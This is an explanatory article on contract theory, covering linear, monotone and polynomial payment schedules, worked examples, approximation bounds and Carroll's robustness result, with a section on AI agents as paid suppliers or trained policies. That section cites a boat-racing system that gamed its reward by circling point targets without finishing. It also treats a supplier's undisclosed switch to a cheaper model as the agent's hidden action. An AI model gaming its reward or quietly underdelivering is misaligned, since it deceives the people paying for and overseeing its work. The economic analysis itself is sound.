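# Linear, monotone and polynomial reward schedules for incentivising AI agents

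## Hidden actions, payments and what it means to restrict a schedule

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work that the payer cannot watch. One party, the principal, wants the work done and receives whatever comes of it. The other, the agent, chooses how to do the work and bears the cost. The principal sees the result but not the effort, so she can only tie payments to results. A contract, or reward schedule, assigns a payment to each outcome she might observe. A salesperson's commission and a bonus for finishing a building on time are both reward schedules. Without such a schedule, the agent bears the full cost of working harder and gets none of the benefit, a problem economists call moral hazard.

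The classic results date mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, and two of the people behind them, Bengt Holmström and Oliver Hart, received the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. Computer scientists took up the subject later, partly because so much paid work now runs through online platforms and, increasingly, AI agents. Much of their research examines what the principal loses and gains by using a simple schedule. She could choose any list of payments, but she tends to choose from a small family, most often a fixed share of the proceeds.

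### The model and a running example

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the agent a finite list of actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth xⱼ to the principal. She announces a payment tⱼ for each outcome, the agent picks an action, chance picks the outcome, and she pays. Write Rᵢ for the expected outcome of action i and Tᵢ for its expected payment. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, so:

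- the agent's expected utility is Tᵢ − cᵢ;
- the principal's expected payoff is Rᵢ − Tᵢ;
- the two add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action.

The payments cancel out of the sum, but they still affect welfare because they determine which action the agent takes. They also determine how the two parties split the proceeds.

The agent takes the action with the highest Tᵢ − cᵢ. One action always has zero cost, so the agent can choose to make no effort. Only the agent's choice is hidden from the principal, who knows every available action, its cost and the probability of each outcome it can produce.

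Dütting and colleagues work with a small example that is useful for almost everything that follows.

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 7 | Cost | Expected outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the principal sees an outcome of 1, she can suspect action 2, which produces it three times as often as action 3, but she cannot be sure. Suppose she pays (0, 1, 3) for outcomes 0, 1 and 7 respectively. The agent expects a payment of 2 from action 2 and 8/3 from action 3. After costs, it expects to keep 1 from action 2 and 2/3 from action 3, so it takes action 2, leaving the principal with an expected 4 − 2 = 2.

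Now suppose she drops the payment for outcome 1 and pays (0, 0, 3). The agent gets 1/2 from either action 2 or action 3. By the usual convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it takes action 3 and her payoff rises to 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. She has cut the agent's pay and obtained more effort, because the payment for outcome 1 mostly rewarded the wrong action. The result barely depends on the tie-breaking convention. If she pays 3.01 for outcome 7, the agent strictly prefers action 3, and the change costs her less than 0.01 on average.

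### Why the agent cannot simply buy the project

The model also requires payments to be non-negative, which economists call limited liability. Without this rule, the principal could solve the problem by charging the agent 4, the highest welfare of any action, and handing over whatever the work brings in. In the example, this schedule is tⱼ = xⱼ − 4, or (−4, −3, 3). The agent's expected utility would then be Rᵢ − cᵢ − 4, which is welfare minus a constant, so the agent would choose the action with the highest welfare and break even on average. The principal would receive 4 whatever the outcome.

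Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, write the solution in this form but set it aside as unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that it requires an agent who is risk-neutral and not short of money. The example shows why both conditions matter. One time in six, action 3 yields an outcome of only 1, and the agent, having paid 4 and spent 2, loses 5. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, remark that few salespeople could buy the company they sell for. Much of the older economics literature rules out the sale by assuming that the agent is risk-averse, while the computer-science literature mostly keeps the agent risk-neutral and bans negative payments.

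### Finding the best schedule

With the ban in place, the principal can find her best schedule by a method usually credited to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's work of 1983. She takes the actions one at a time and asks, for each, what is the cheapest schedule under which the agent prefers it to all the others. For action i she has to

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

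The payments appear only in weighted sums, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at large scale. It has one variable per outcome and one constraint per rival action. After finding the lowest expected payment for each action, she subtracts it from that action's expected outcome and picks the action with the largest difference.

In the example she solves three programs, one for each action. Action 1 needs no payment and brings her nothing. For action 2, the agent's expected payment has to cover a cost of 1. Paying 2 for outcome 7 alone does this exactly and leaves her 4 − 1 = 3. For action 3, the constraint that matters is the comparison with action 2. It simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3, so the payment for outcome 7 must exceed the payment for outcome 1 by at least 3. The cheapest schedule that satisfies this pays 3 for outcome 7 and nothing otherwise. It costs 2.5 on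 average and leaves her 3.5, the highest of the three payoffs, so (0, 0, 3) is the best schedule of any kind.

The principal still gets 0.5 less than the 4 she would get by selling the project, and the agent keeps the difference. A payment of 2.4 for outcome 7 would cover the cost of action 3, but the agent would prefer action 2, which would leave it with 0.2 rather than nothing. The principal has to pay more than 2.4 because she cannot see which of the two actions the agent chose.

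The principal pays for outcome 7 because it best separates action 3 from action 2. It is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, whereas outcome 1 is only a third as likely. When there are only two actions, or two plus a do-nothing action that always yields zero, as here, the principal can best induce the costlier one by paying only for the outcome with the highest such ratio. This rule does not always hold with more actions, but Dütting and colleagues show in their 2018 paper that for n actions some optimal schedule has at most n − 1 positive payments. With four actions and a hundred possible outcomes, for example, the principal can get her best payoff while paying for at most three outcomes.

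### Which actions a schedule can induce

Sometimes a linear program has no solution because no schedule makes the agent take the action. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that, up to tie-breaking, an action is implementable if and only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution over outcomes at a lower average cost.

To see why, add a fourth action to the example. It costs 1.5 and yields outcome 0 half the time, outcome 1 with probability 1/12 and outcome 7 with probability 5/12. An agent could get the same distribution by tossing a coin between actions 1 and 3, at an average cost of 1. Payments depend only on outcomes, so every schedule pays the coin toss and the fourth action the same on average, and the coin toss leaves the agent 0.5 better off on average. At least one of actions 1 and 3 must do as well as their average, so the agent prefers that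 action to the fourth whatever the principal pays. Conversely, an action is implementable if no mixture of other actions gives the same distribution at a lower average cost. This follows from linear programming duality, which turns the search for payments into a search for such a mixture.

An action that no schedule can induce is never the best one for the two parties together. Some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes at lower cost, so its average welfare is higher, and at least one action in the mixture must have higher welfare than the action that can't be induced. Restricting the schedule, however, can make useful actions impossible to induce.

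### The classes of schedule

Most of the definitions below come from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. In every class the payments for possible outcomes must also be non-negative.

| Class | Payment for an outcome worth x | Example for outcomes 0, 1, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | αx, a fixed share | (0, 0.5, 3.5), with α = 1/2 |
| Affine | a + αx, a constant plus a share | (1, 1.25, 2.75), with a = 1 and α = 1/4 |
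| Polynomial of degree d | a + bx + cx² + …, up to xᵈ | (0, 0.5, 0), from x(7 − x)/12 |
| Monotone | anything that never falls as x rises | (0, 0, 3) |
| Bounded | anything between 0 and a cap B | (2, 0, 3), with B = 3 |

Linear schedules are a special case of affine ones, affine schedules are polynomials of degree 1, and each degree of polynomial includes all the lower degrees. Every linear schedule is monotone. Dütting and colleagues list affine schedules as monotone too, which is true only if the slope is not negative. For example, the schedule 7 − x is affine but not monotone, because it pays 7, 6 and 0 when x is 0, 1 and 7. A principal would rarely have a reason to use such a schedule.

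Some schedules, such as x², are both polynomial and monotone, but neither class contains the other. The schedule x(7 − x)/12 in the table is polynomial but not monotone, because it pays more for a middling outcome than for a good one. A flat bonus for outcomes above some target is monotone, but no low-degree polynomial reproduces it when there are many possible outcomes.

Requiring a schedule to be a polynomial of a given degree restricts it only when the degree is small compared with the number of outcomes. A polynomial of degree m − 1 can pass through any m points, so with three outcomes the quadratics include every schedule. The optimum (0, 0, 3), for instance, is x(x − 1)/14. That formula is slightly negative between 0 and 1, so it would break limited liability if an outcome of 0.5 could occur.

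A bound limits the size of payments but not their shape. Research on learning schedules by trial usually scales outcomes and payments to lie between 0 and 1, so every linear schedule with a share of at most 1 is also bounded. A cap can make some actions impossible to induce. In the example, action 3 requires two payments to differ by 3, so no schedule with a cap below 3 can induce it.

### Why restrict the schedule at all

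A smaller class of schedules can never do better than the unrestricted optimum when the model is exactly right, and in the example the best linear schedule gives the principal only 3. The reasons for restricting schedules come from the model's assumptions.

One reason to restrict a schedule is that optimal schedules are hard to interpret. The constraints of the optimisation problem determine the payments, which bear little resemblance to those in real contracts and can even be lower for a better outcome. A principal who has to explain the terms to an agent or to her accountant may reasonably prefer to pay a fixed percentage of the outcome's value.

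Optimal schedules are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true cost of action 3 is 2.01 and the principal believes it is 2. Under (0, 0, 3) the agent now slightly prefers action 2, and the principal's payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.5, a loss of more than a quarter from an error of half a percent. The best linear schedule in the example also leaves the agent indifferent between two actions and fails in the same way, but it is easier to repair. The principal can always raise the agent's share a little, and a small overshoot costs her only a little. With a long list of payments, which ones to raise and which to lower depends on the probabilities she is unsure of.

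The need for those probabilities is, to my mind's-eye accounting of a real principal's position, the heaviest burden.

With n actions and m outcomes, the linear programs take n × m probabilities and n costs as inputs, and the solution is optimal only if the list of actions is complete. An employer who knows roughly how much good and bad work bring in on average does not have all of this information. A company that gives a task to an AI agent knows even less, because the agent may have options that nobody at the company has thought of.

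### Where an AI agent fits in

Researchers have put AI systems in the agent's role in three ways: as suppliers paid for output, as policies that a developer trains on the schedule, and as models given a prompt that describes the pay. A result about one need not hold for the others.

The company that supplies the AI fits the role of agent most directly. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines an AI agent's utility as the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. The hidden action is typically the choice of language model. A user who sends off medical records for a summary cannot see whether a strong model or a cheap one wrote it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats each action as a generative model and its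 cost as the computing power it uses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) also lets the agent choose a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models write in and providers usually bill by.

As evidence that money drives such agents, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort setting was medium. This is decent evidence that money drives the provider, which saved computing costs but lost some quality, but it is little evidence that the software itself responds to payment. The usual defence of limited liability is that the principal has more money than the agent. A person hiring a large AI company has less, so limited liability needs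 a different defence here.

For a trained policy, the schedule is the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this parallel but note that a human worker has their own interests, whereas a designer gives an AI system its goal. They argue that a conflict of interest still arises when the reward differs from what the designer wanted. Their example is a boat-racing game in which a system learned to circle through point-scoring targets without finishing the race.

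*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalises the parallel. A designer picks a reward, and a language model responds by maximising its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty corresponds to the agent's cost. In the paper's example, a model originally answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the reward equals the user's values, the neutral share rises to 23%. If the reward is instead 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, which is an affine schedule with a slope of 3, the neutral share rises to 69%, and the user's average value increases from 1.23 to 1.69.

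Unlike in the original model, the designer here loses nothing by giving reward points, so she has no reason to limit them. She avoids a very steep slope because an AI model pulled too far from its original behaviour starts to produce high-scoring nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward, and the best rule within the cap is a step function that gives nothing below a threshold and the full amount above it. This rule is monotone and bounded but far from linear. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the AI model's response unchanged, so linear and affine schedules become equivalent and the original ban on negative payments no longer constrains her.

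The agent in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) falls between the supplier and the trained policy. It learns its behaviour over a sequence of decisions, but it has its own preferences, and the principal influences it through payments that depend on outcomes.

A model that only reads about pay is the weakest fit. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters, and found that verbal offers of money had no detectable effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that each had itself ranked highly. Blind judges preferred this work to work done for low-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons,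 so the tasks did leave room for better work.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes that an incentive must be something the principal can set and the agent can observe, must depend on verified results, and must change the agent's options or its payoff. Persuasive text in a prompt does not meet these requirements, and it had no detectable effect on success in Su's experiment of 240 runs. Giving the models more resources did raise success on the hardest tasks, from 60% to 100%. This does not show a response to incentives either, because more computing power would help even an agent that is indifferent to rewards.

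Unlike the studies with null results, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports effects, which vary with the model and the wording. It finds that the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it in all but one of the models tested. Such effects may be real, but no money changes hands in these experiments, and the theory of schedules does not predict how large the effects should be.

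## Linear schedules: which actions they can induce and what they cost

With a linear schedule, the principal chooses only the share α, so a single diagram shows what the agent would do for each value of α.

### The upper envelope

An agent that takes action i expects a payment of αRᵢ and bears a cost of cᵢ, so its expected payoff is αRᵢ − cᵢ. Plotted against α from 0 to 1, this payoff is a straight line that starts at −cᵢ and has slope Rᵢ. At each share α, the agent takes the action with the highest line. The highest segments form a bent curve called the upper envelope.

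In the running example, the lines are 0 for action 1, 4α − 1 for action 2 and 6α − 2 for action 3. Action 2 overtakes action 1 at α = 1/4, and action 3 overtakes action 2 at α = 1/2. The principal keeps (1 − α)Rᵢ.

| Share α | Agent's action | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Just below 1/2 | 2 | almost 1 | just over 2 | 3 |
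| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The principal's payoff jumps up when the agent switches to a more productive action and slides down in between, because a larger share that changes nothing only costs her money. She therefore needs to check only the switching points. If the agent moves from action k to action i, the switch comes at

α = (cᵢ − cₖ) / (Rᵢ − Rₖ),

which is the extra cost divided by the extra expected outcome. Here both switching points leave her 3. She has no reason of her own to prefer α = 1/2, although it creates 1 more in welfare, because the agent gets all of the increase.

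That is 0.5 less than she gets from the optimal schedule, (0, 0, 3). Action 3 requires a gap of at least 3 between the payments for outcomes 7 and 1. A linear schedule pays 7α and α for them, a difference of 6α, so α must be at least 1/2. The payments are then at least 3.5 and 0.5, each 0.5 higher than in the optimal schedule. Action 3 always produces one of these two outcomes, so she always pays at least 0.5 more.

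Dütting and colleagues show that expected outcome, cost and welfare all rise from left to right along the envelope. Expected outcome rises because once a steeper line crosses above a flatter one, it stays above it. Cost also rises, assuming that an action with a higher expected outcome always costs more. Welfare rises because the height of an action's line at α = 1 is its welfare. If a lower-cost action also had higher welfare, its line would be higher at both α = 0 and α = 1, and therefore everywhere between, so the higher-cost action would never appear on the envelope. The last action on the envelope has the highest welfare of any action, and a principal who gives the agent the whole outcome (α = 1) always gets it.

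Linear schedules cannot induce some actions. Suppose three actions yield 1, 3 and 6 for certain and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. The agent prefers the middle action to the free one only if its share α is above 1/2, but once α is above 2/5 it prefers the most expensive action to both. No share therefore induces the middle action, although an unrestricted principal could induce it by paying 1 for outcome 3 and nothing otherwise. An agent that took the most expensive action two times in five and the free one otherwise would also produce 3 on average, at an average cost of only 0.8. Hermalin and Katz's test for unrestricted schedules rules out an action only if a cheaper mixture reproduces its whole distribution over outcomes. Under a linear schedule, the cheaper mixture only has to match the average outcome, so more actions are ruled out.

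For the same reason, the principal needs only each action's cost and expected outcome to find her best share. Two settings that match on these have the same envelope, however much their probabilities differ. The worst-case argument for linear schedules, given later, also relies on needing so little information.

### How much a linear schedule can lose

Suppose an agent produces an outcome of 1 if it idles and 3 if it works, both with certainty, and working costs it 4/3. The outcome reveals the action, so an unrestricted principal can pay 4/3 for outcome 3 and nothing for outcome 1, and keep 5/3. Under a linear schedule, the agent works only if its share α is at least 2/3, which leaves the principal at most 1. The principal also gets 1 by paying nothing and letting the agent idle, so the approximation ratio is 5/3. The linear schedule does worse because a share of 2/3 pays the agent 2/3 even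 for idling, so the principal has to pay 2 instead of 4/3 to make working worthwhile.

In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues write that the optimal schedule is linear when there are only two outcomes. The example shows that this also requires the worse outcome to be worth nothing. With two outcomes, some optimal schedule pays only for the better one, but a linear schedule pays the same share of each outcome's value, so it also pays for the worse one unless that value is zero.

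Even so, when there are only two outcomes, the best linear schedule gives the principal at least half her optimal payoff. Some optimal schedule has the form α(x − x₁), where x₁ is the value of the worse outcome and α is at most 1. The linear schedule αx has the same slope, so it induces the same action, and it costs her at most x₁ more. Paying nothing is also a linear schedule, and it brings her at least x₁. The better of these two linear schedules therefore gives her at least half the optimum.

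Larger problems allow larger losses. In their 2018 paper Dütting and colleagues establish how bad the approximation ratio can get when one feature of the problem is fixed and everything else can vary:

| Fixed feature | Worst approximation ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of actions, n | n |
| Highest expected outcome divided by lowest, H | of order log H |
| Highest cost divided by lowest, C | of order log C |
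| Number of outcomes, if three or more | no limit |

"Of order log H" means that the worst ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of H, so each doubling of H adds a roughly constant amount. More exactly, if the actions are sorted into brackets by expected outcome (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on), the ratio is at most twice the number of brackets that contain an action. If they are sorted by cost instead, the ratio is at most four times the number of brackets that contain an action.

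The bound of n follows from the envelope, along which welfare rises in steps as the agent switches from one action to the next. At each switching point the agent is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the principal receives the whole increase in welfare. The increase therefore cannot exceed her payoff at that point, which cannot exceed her best linear payoff. Since there are at most n steps, the highest welfare is at most n times her best linear payoff. No schedule of any kind can give her more than the highest welfare, because she must at least cover the agent's cost.

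The proof counts only actions on the envelope, so adding actions off the envelope does not weaken the bound. The proof also compares the linear payoff with welfare, which is often more than any schedule could give the principal. In the running example, the bound is 3, while the true ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

### The equal revenue construction

The example with outcomes 1 and 3 is the smallest case of a family that shows the bound of n to be tight. Choose a small number ε. Action i yields a certain outcome of 1/εⁱ⁻¹ and costs i − ε(i − 1) less than that, so its welfare is i − ε(i − 1). Outcomes and costs grow exponentially, while welfare grows by slightly less than 1 at each step. Setting ε = 1/3 with two actions gives back the example above. With ε = 1/10 and four actions, the numbers are:

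| Action | Outcome | Cost | Welfare | Lowest share that induces it | Principal's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The name "equal revenue" comes from the last column, where the principal gets 1 whichever action she induces. An unrestricted principal keeps 3.7 by paying 996.3 for an outcome of 1,000 and nothing for any other outcome. As ε shrinks, her payoff approaches 4, the number of actions.

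Under the linear schedule, the difference goes to the agent. At a share of 0.999, an agent that produces an outcome of only 100 receives 99.9 and keeps 2.7 after costs. To make action 4 as attractive, the principal has to let the agent keep 2.7 for that action too. The unrestricted schedule avoids this expense because it pays nothing for an outcome of 100.

Here each action has its own outcome, so four actions need four outcomes. To show that three outcomes are enough, Dütting and colleagues first replace each certain outcome with a chance of the same prize of 1,000. Action 3, for example, now yields 1,000 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. This leaves expected outcomes, and therefore all linear payoffs, unchanged. They then let action 4, and no other action, occasionally yield 1,001 instead of 1,000. If this happens one time in a thousand, the principal can pay 996,300 for an outcome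 of 1,001 and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 4, she keeps about 3.7, and her best linear payoff remains close to 1. The same construction works for any number of actions, so the ratio has no limit. The benchmark is hard to take seriously, though, because the principal pays almost a million for an outcome worth about a thousand, which a cap on payments would rule out.

These results hold even under the monotone likelihood ratio property, a standard regularity condition under which a better outcome is always stronger evidence of a costlier action, so they don't depend on unusual probabilities. Moving from linear schedules to the larger class of monotone schedules does not necessarily help, because a different construction shows that the worst ratio is still at least n − 1.

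### Small changes that shrink the gap

The equal revenue construction depends on exact costs. If all the costs in the table rise by 1%, action 4 costs 1,006.3 and is no longer worth taking. The best unrestricted schedule then induces action 3 and brings the principal about 1.8, while the best linear schedule still brings her 1, so the approximation ratio halves.

A principal rarely knows an agent's costs that precisely. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent with a private cost per unit of effort, c, called its type. Action i takes γᵢ units of effort and so costs the agent γᵢc. The principal knows only the probability distribution of c. If she is not restricted to linear schedules, she can offer a menu of schedules from which the agent picks one.

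The worst ratio for a linear schedule is still at most n in this model. With enough uncertainty, it falls to a constant that does not depend on the number of actions, because an agent of type c with a share α makes the same choice as an agent of type c/α that keeps everything. If the principal offers half the proceeds, each type works as hard as would be efficient for a type with twice its costs. When types are widely spread, the revenue from low-cost agents then roughly covers the welfare that high-cost agents could have created.

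How good the guarantee is depends on the distribution:

- If types start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, some linear schedule earns at least half the optimal revenue and a quarter of the highest welfare.
- If types are uniform from zero up to a cost so high that the principal would not want that agent to work, a linear schedule is exactly optimal.
- If the lowest type is above zero, higher costs are again never more likely, and types up to three times the lowest supply at most a third of the welfare, some linear schedule earns at least a ninth of the welfare.

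Alon and colleagues advise against taking such constants literally. The useful distinction is whether a ratio grows with the number of actions.

The size of the gap depends on how widely welfare is spread across types, and widely varying costs do not guarantee that spread. Suppose that c is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 100, but the work is worth doing only for agents with costs barely above 1. The principal may as well assume that she faces one of those agents, and the gap is again of order n.

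Optimal schedules are also harder to use when agents' types are private. Even with two outcomes, the optimal menu can need at least (n − 1)/2 different schedules. The principal can earn less when the agent is likely to have lower costs, because a very capable agent may exploit payments designed for a less capable one.

The guarantee can fail when types also differ in what their work produces. *Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of types, even when every type has only two actions. In the paper's construction, type k can either do nothing or produce an outcome worth 2⁻ᵏ at a cost of 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). The optimal schedule pays the cost of each outcome, which is x − x² for an outcome worth x. The principal's profit per agent therefore falls by a factor of four from each type to the next, but each type is four times as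 common as the one before, so every type contributes the same total profit.

A linear schedule must pay the agent a share of at least 1/2 to get work from type 1, 3/4 for type 2 and 7/8 for type 3. Each increase reduces what the principal keeps from the types that were already working. Whatever share she chooses, she earns at most twice what one type contributes under the optimal schedule. With twenty types, that is at most a tenth of the optimum, which a quadratic schedule would achieve in full.

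Castiglioni and colleagues defend linear schedules on computational grounds. They prove that, with many types, it is NP-hard to find a schedule that guarantees a loss factor growing appreciably more slowly than the number of types, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Linear schedules are therefore about as good as anything a principal could reliably compute in the worst case. This argument is weaker in easy cases such as their own construction, where x − x² is simple to write down. They also show that an optimal schedule can be computed efficiently when either the number of types or the number of outcomes is fixed.

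The gap also shrinks if the agent is not a perfect maximiser. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, scale the problem so that no expected outcome exceeds 1 and let the agent accept any action whose payoff is within δ of the best. Among these it takes the one that the principal prefers. For any γ between 0 and 1, some linear schedule then brings her at least this fraction of the highest welfare:

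(1 − γ) / (⌈log₁₊δ(1/γ)⌉ + 1),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 1/2, the fraction is one eighteenth, whether the agent has twenty actions or twenty million. The proof divides the possible shares into intervals, each reaching 1 + δ times as far as the one before. Within an interval, an action that the agent would take at a slightly higher share is already close enough to its best. The number of intervals, not the number of actions, then limits the loss.

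In the table with four actions, a tolerance of 1 (a thousandth of the top outcome) lets the principal induce action 4 with a share of about 0.998 and keep 2.1 instead of 1. But the result assumes that the agent resolves near-ties in her favour. Dütting and colleagues point to evidence that employees sometimes give their employers more effort than the pay requires. The guarantee does not cover a supplier that picks the cheaper of two nearly equal options.

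### When a large loss is likely

The ratio can be large only if there are many actions and both their expected outcomes and their costs are widely spread. Dütting and colleagues remark that few if any of the popular versions of the model meet all three conditions.

Raise the share slowly from 0 to 1. The agent's payoff grows at a rate equal to the expected outcome R of the action it is taking. It starts at 0 and ends at the highest welfare, W. Let V be the principal's best linear payoff. At every share (1 − α)R is at most V, so R is at most V/(1 − α). R also never exceeds R*, the expected outcome of the action with the highest welfare. Adding up the growth over all shares gives

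W ≤ V × (1 + ln(R*/V)).

Since no schedule can bring the principal more than W, this limits the approximation ratio. It also gives minimum requirements for a ratio of a given size:

| Approximation ratio | Actions on the envelope, at least | Spread of expected outcomes H, at least | Cost of the best action as a share of its expected outcome, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 55 | 91% |
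| 10 | 10 | 8,100 | 99.9% |

The column for H is of little use if an idle agent produces nothing, because H is then infinite, but the last column applies in every case. The principal can lose a factor of ten only if the work is worth barely more than it costs.

A twofold loss is much easier to reach, and losing half the profit is serious for most businesses. The bounds rule out very large losses in ordinary conditions, but they do not show that a linear schedule is good enough for a particular job.

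An AI supplier easily meets the condition on the number of actions if its hidden action is a choice of language model and token budget, since every combination counts as an action. Dütting and colleagues expect AI agents to have "vast and dynamic action spaces", though they give no figures for the spread of costs or outcomes. Costs could plausibly also be far apart. A model that costs ten times as much per token and writes a hundred times as many tokens costs a thousand times as much to run.

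The spread of outcomes depends on the job. Suppose that a finished task has a fixed value, and that a model costing almost nothing succeeds 60% of the time while the best one succeeds 95% of the time. Their expected outcomes differ by a factor of about 1.6, so the approximation ratio is at most about 1.5. If the cheap model succeeds 1% of the time and the best one 90%, this upper bound rises to 5.5. The bound can be higher still for open-ended work such as a marketing campaign, where a good result can be worth hundreds of times as much as a poor one.

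Computing costs matter at least as much. If the best option's computing costs are a tenth of the value it creates, some linear schedule leaves the user at least 65% of the welfare, however many models the supplier has. Linear schedules are riskiest for tasks where the strongest model is barely worth running. These figures are based on assumed numbers, so measurements of real suppliers' costs and success rates could change the conclusions.

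The ratio means little for an AI system in training, because the designer pays nothing for reward points. The envelope still applies if the system weighs reward against a cost, and the designer can then use a slope above 1 to push the system past the action with the highest welfare. No slope will induce an action like the middle one in the example with outcomes 1, 3 and 6, because a mixture of other actions gives the same expected outcome at a lower cost.

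## Why linear schedules hold up when the agent's options are unknown

The calculations so far assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carroll (2015) drops this assumption in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. His principal knows some of the agent's actions, but there may be others that she cannot list or assign probabilities to. She judges a schedule by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it could bring her over every set of actions that includes the known ones.

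### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose the principal offers a share α. Her guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The agent can always take its best known action, so its expected payoff is at least U, the largest value of αR − c among the known actions.
2. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected payment is also at least U, whatever it does. The payment is α times the outcome, so the expected outcome is at least U/α.
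3. The principal keeps the rest of the outcome, so she gets at least (1 − α)U/α.

In the running example, a share of 1/2 gives the agent 1 from either action 2 or action 3. Any unknown action it prefers must pay it at least 1, and the principal, who keeps an equal share, then gets at least 1 too. She cannot count on more, because the agent might have a free action with an expected outcome just above 2.

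To find the best share, take one known action. The guarantee is (1 − α)(R − c/α), which multiplies out to R + c − αR − c/α. Its slope in α is c/α² − R, which is zero at

α = √(c/R), where the guarantee is (√R − √c)².

With several known actions, the principal calculates the guarantee for each and picks the largest. Action 2 gives a guarantee of 1 at a share of 1/2. Action 3 gives (√6 − √2)², or about 1.07, at a share of about 0.58, so her best linear schedule is the one based on action 3. The table compares it with the schedules from earlier sections.

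| Schedule | Payoff if the known list is complete | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

When the list was complete, the principal had no reason of her own to prefer a share of 1/2 to one of 1/4, but now she has a strong one. At 1/4 the known actions leave the agent with nothing, so it would switch to a free action even if that action produced almost nothing. The last step, from 1/2 to 0.58, is harder to recommend because it adds 0.07 to the guarantee but lowers her payoff by 0.46 if the list turns out to be complete.

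The best share is well above the share that would just cover the agent's costs. If the work costs 1% of what it brings in, the formula gives the agent 10% and guarantees the principal 81% of the expected outcome. If it costs 10%, the agent gets about 32% and the guarantee falls to 47%.

### Why no other schedule guarantees more

The schedule (0, 0, 3) was the best of any kind when the list of actions was complete. Under it, the agent nets 1/2 from either action 2 or action 3. Now suppose the agent also has a free action that yields 7 with a chance just above one in six, and otherwise 0. This action pays the agent slightly more than 1/2 on average, so the agent takes it. The principal then keeps 4 about one time in six, or 0.67 on average, less than a fifth of the 3.5 she expected.

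Carroll proves that this holds beyond the example by constructing, from any schedule, a linear one that guarantees at least as much. The proof is geometric and can be followed using only (0, 0, 3).

On a graph with outcomes on the horizontal axis and payments on the vertical axis, the schedule consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). Any action produces these outcomes with some probabilities, so its expected outcome and expected payment are the coordinates of a point in the triangle with those three points as corners. The agent will not accept an expected payment below 1/2, so only points at or above that height are possible. The worst of these for the principal is the leftmost point at height 1/2. It is on the edge from (0, 0) to (7, 3), where the expected outcome is 7/6, and leaves her 7/6 − 1/2 ≈ 0.67.

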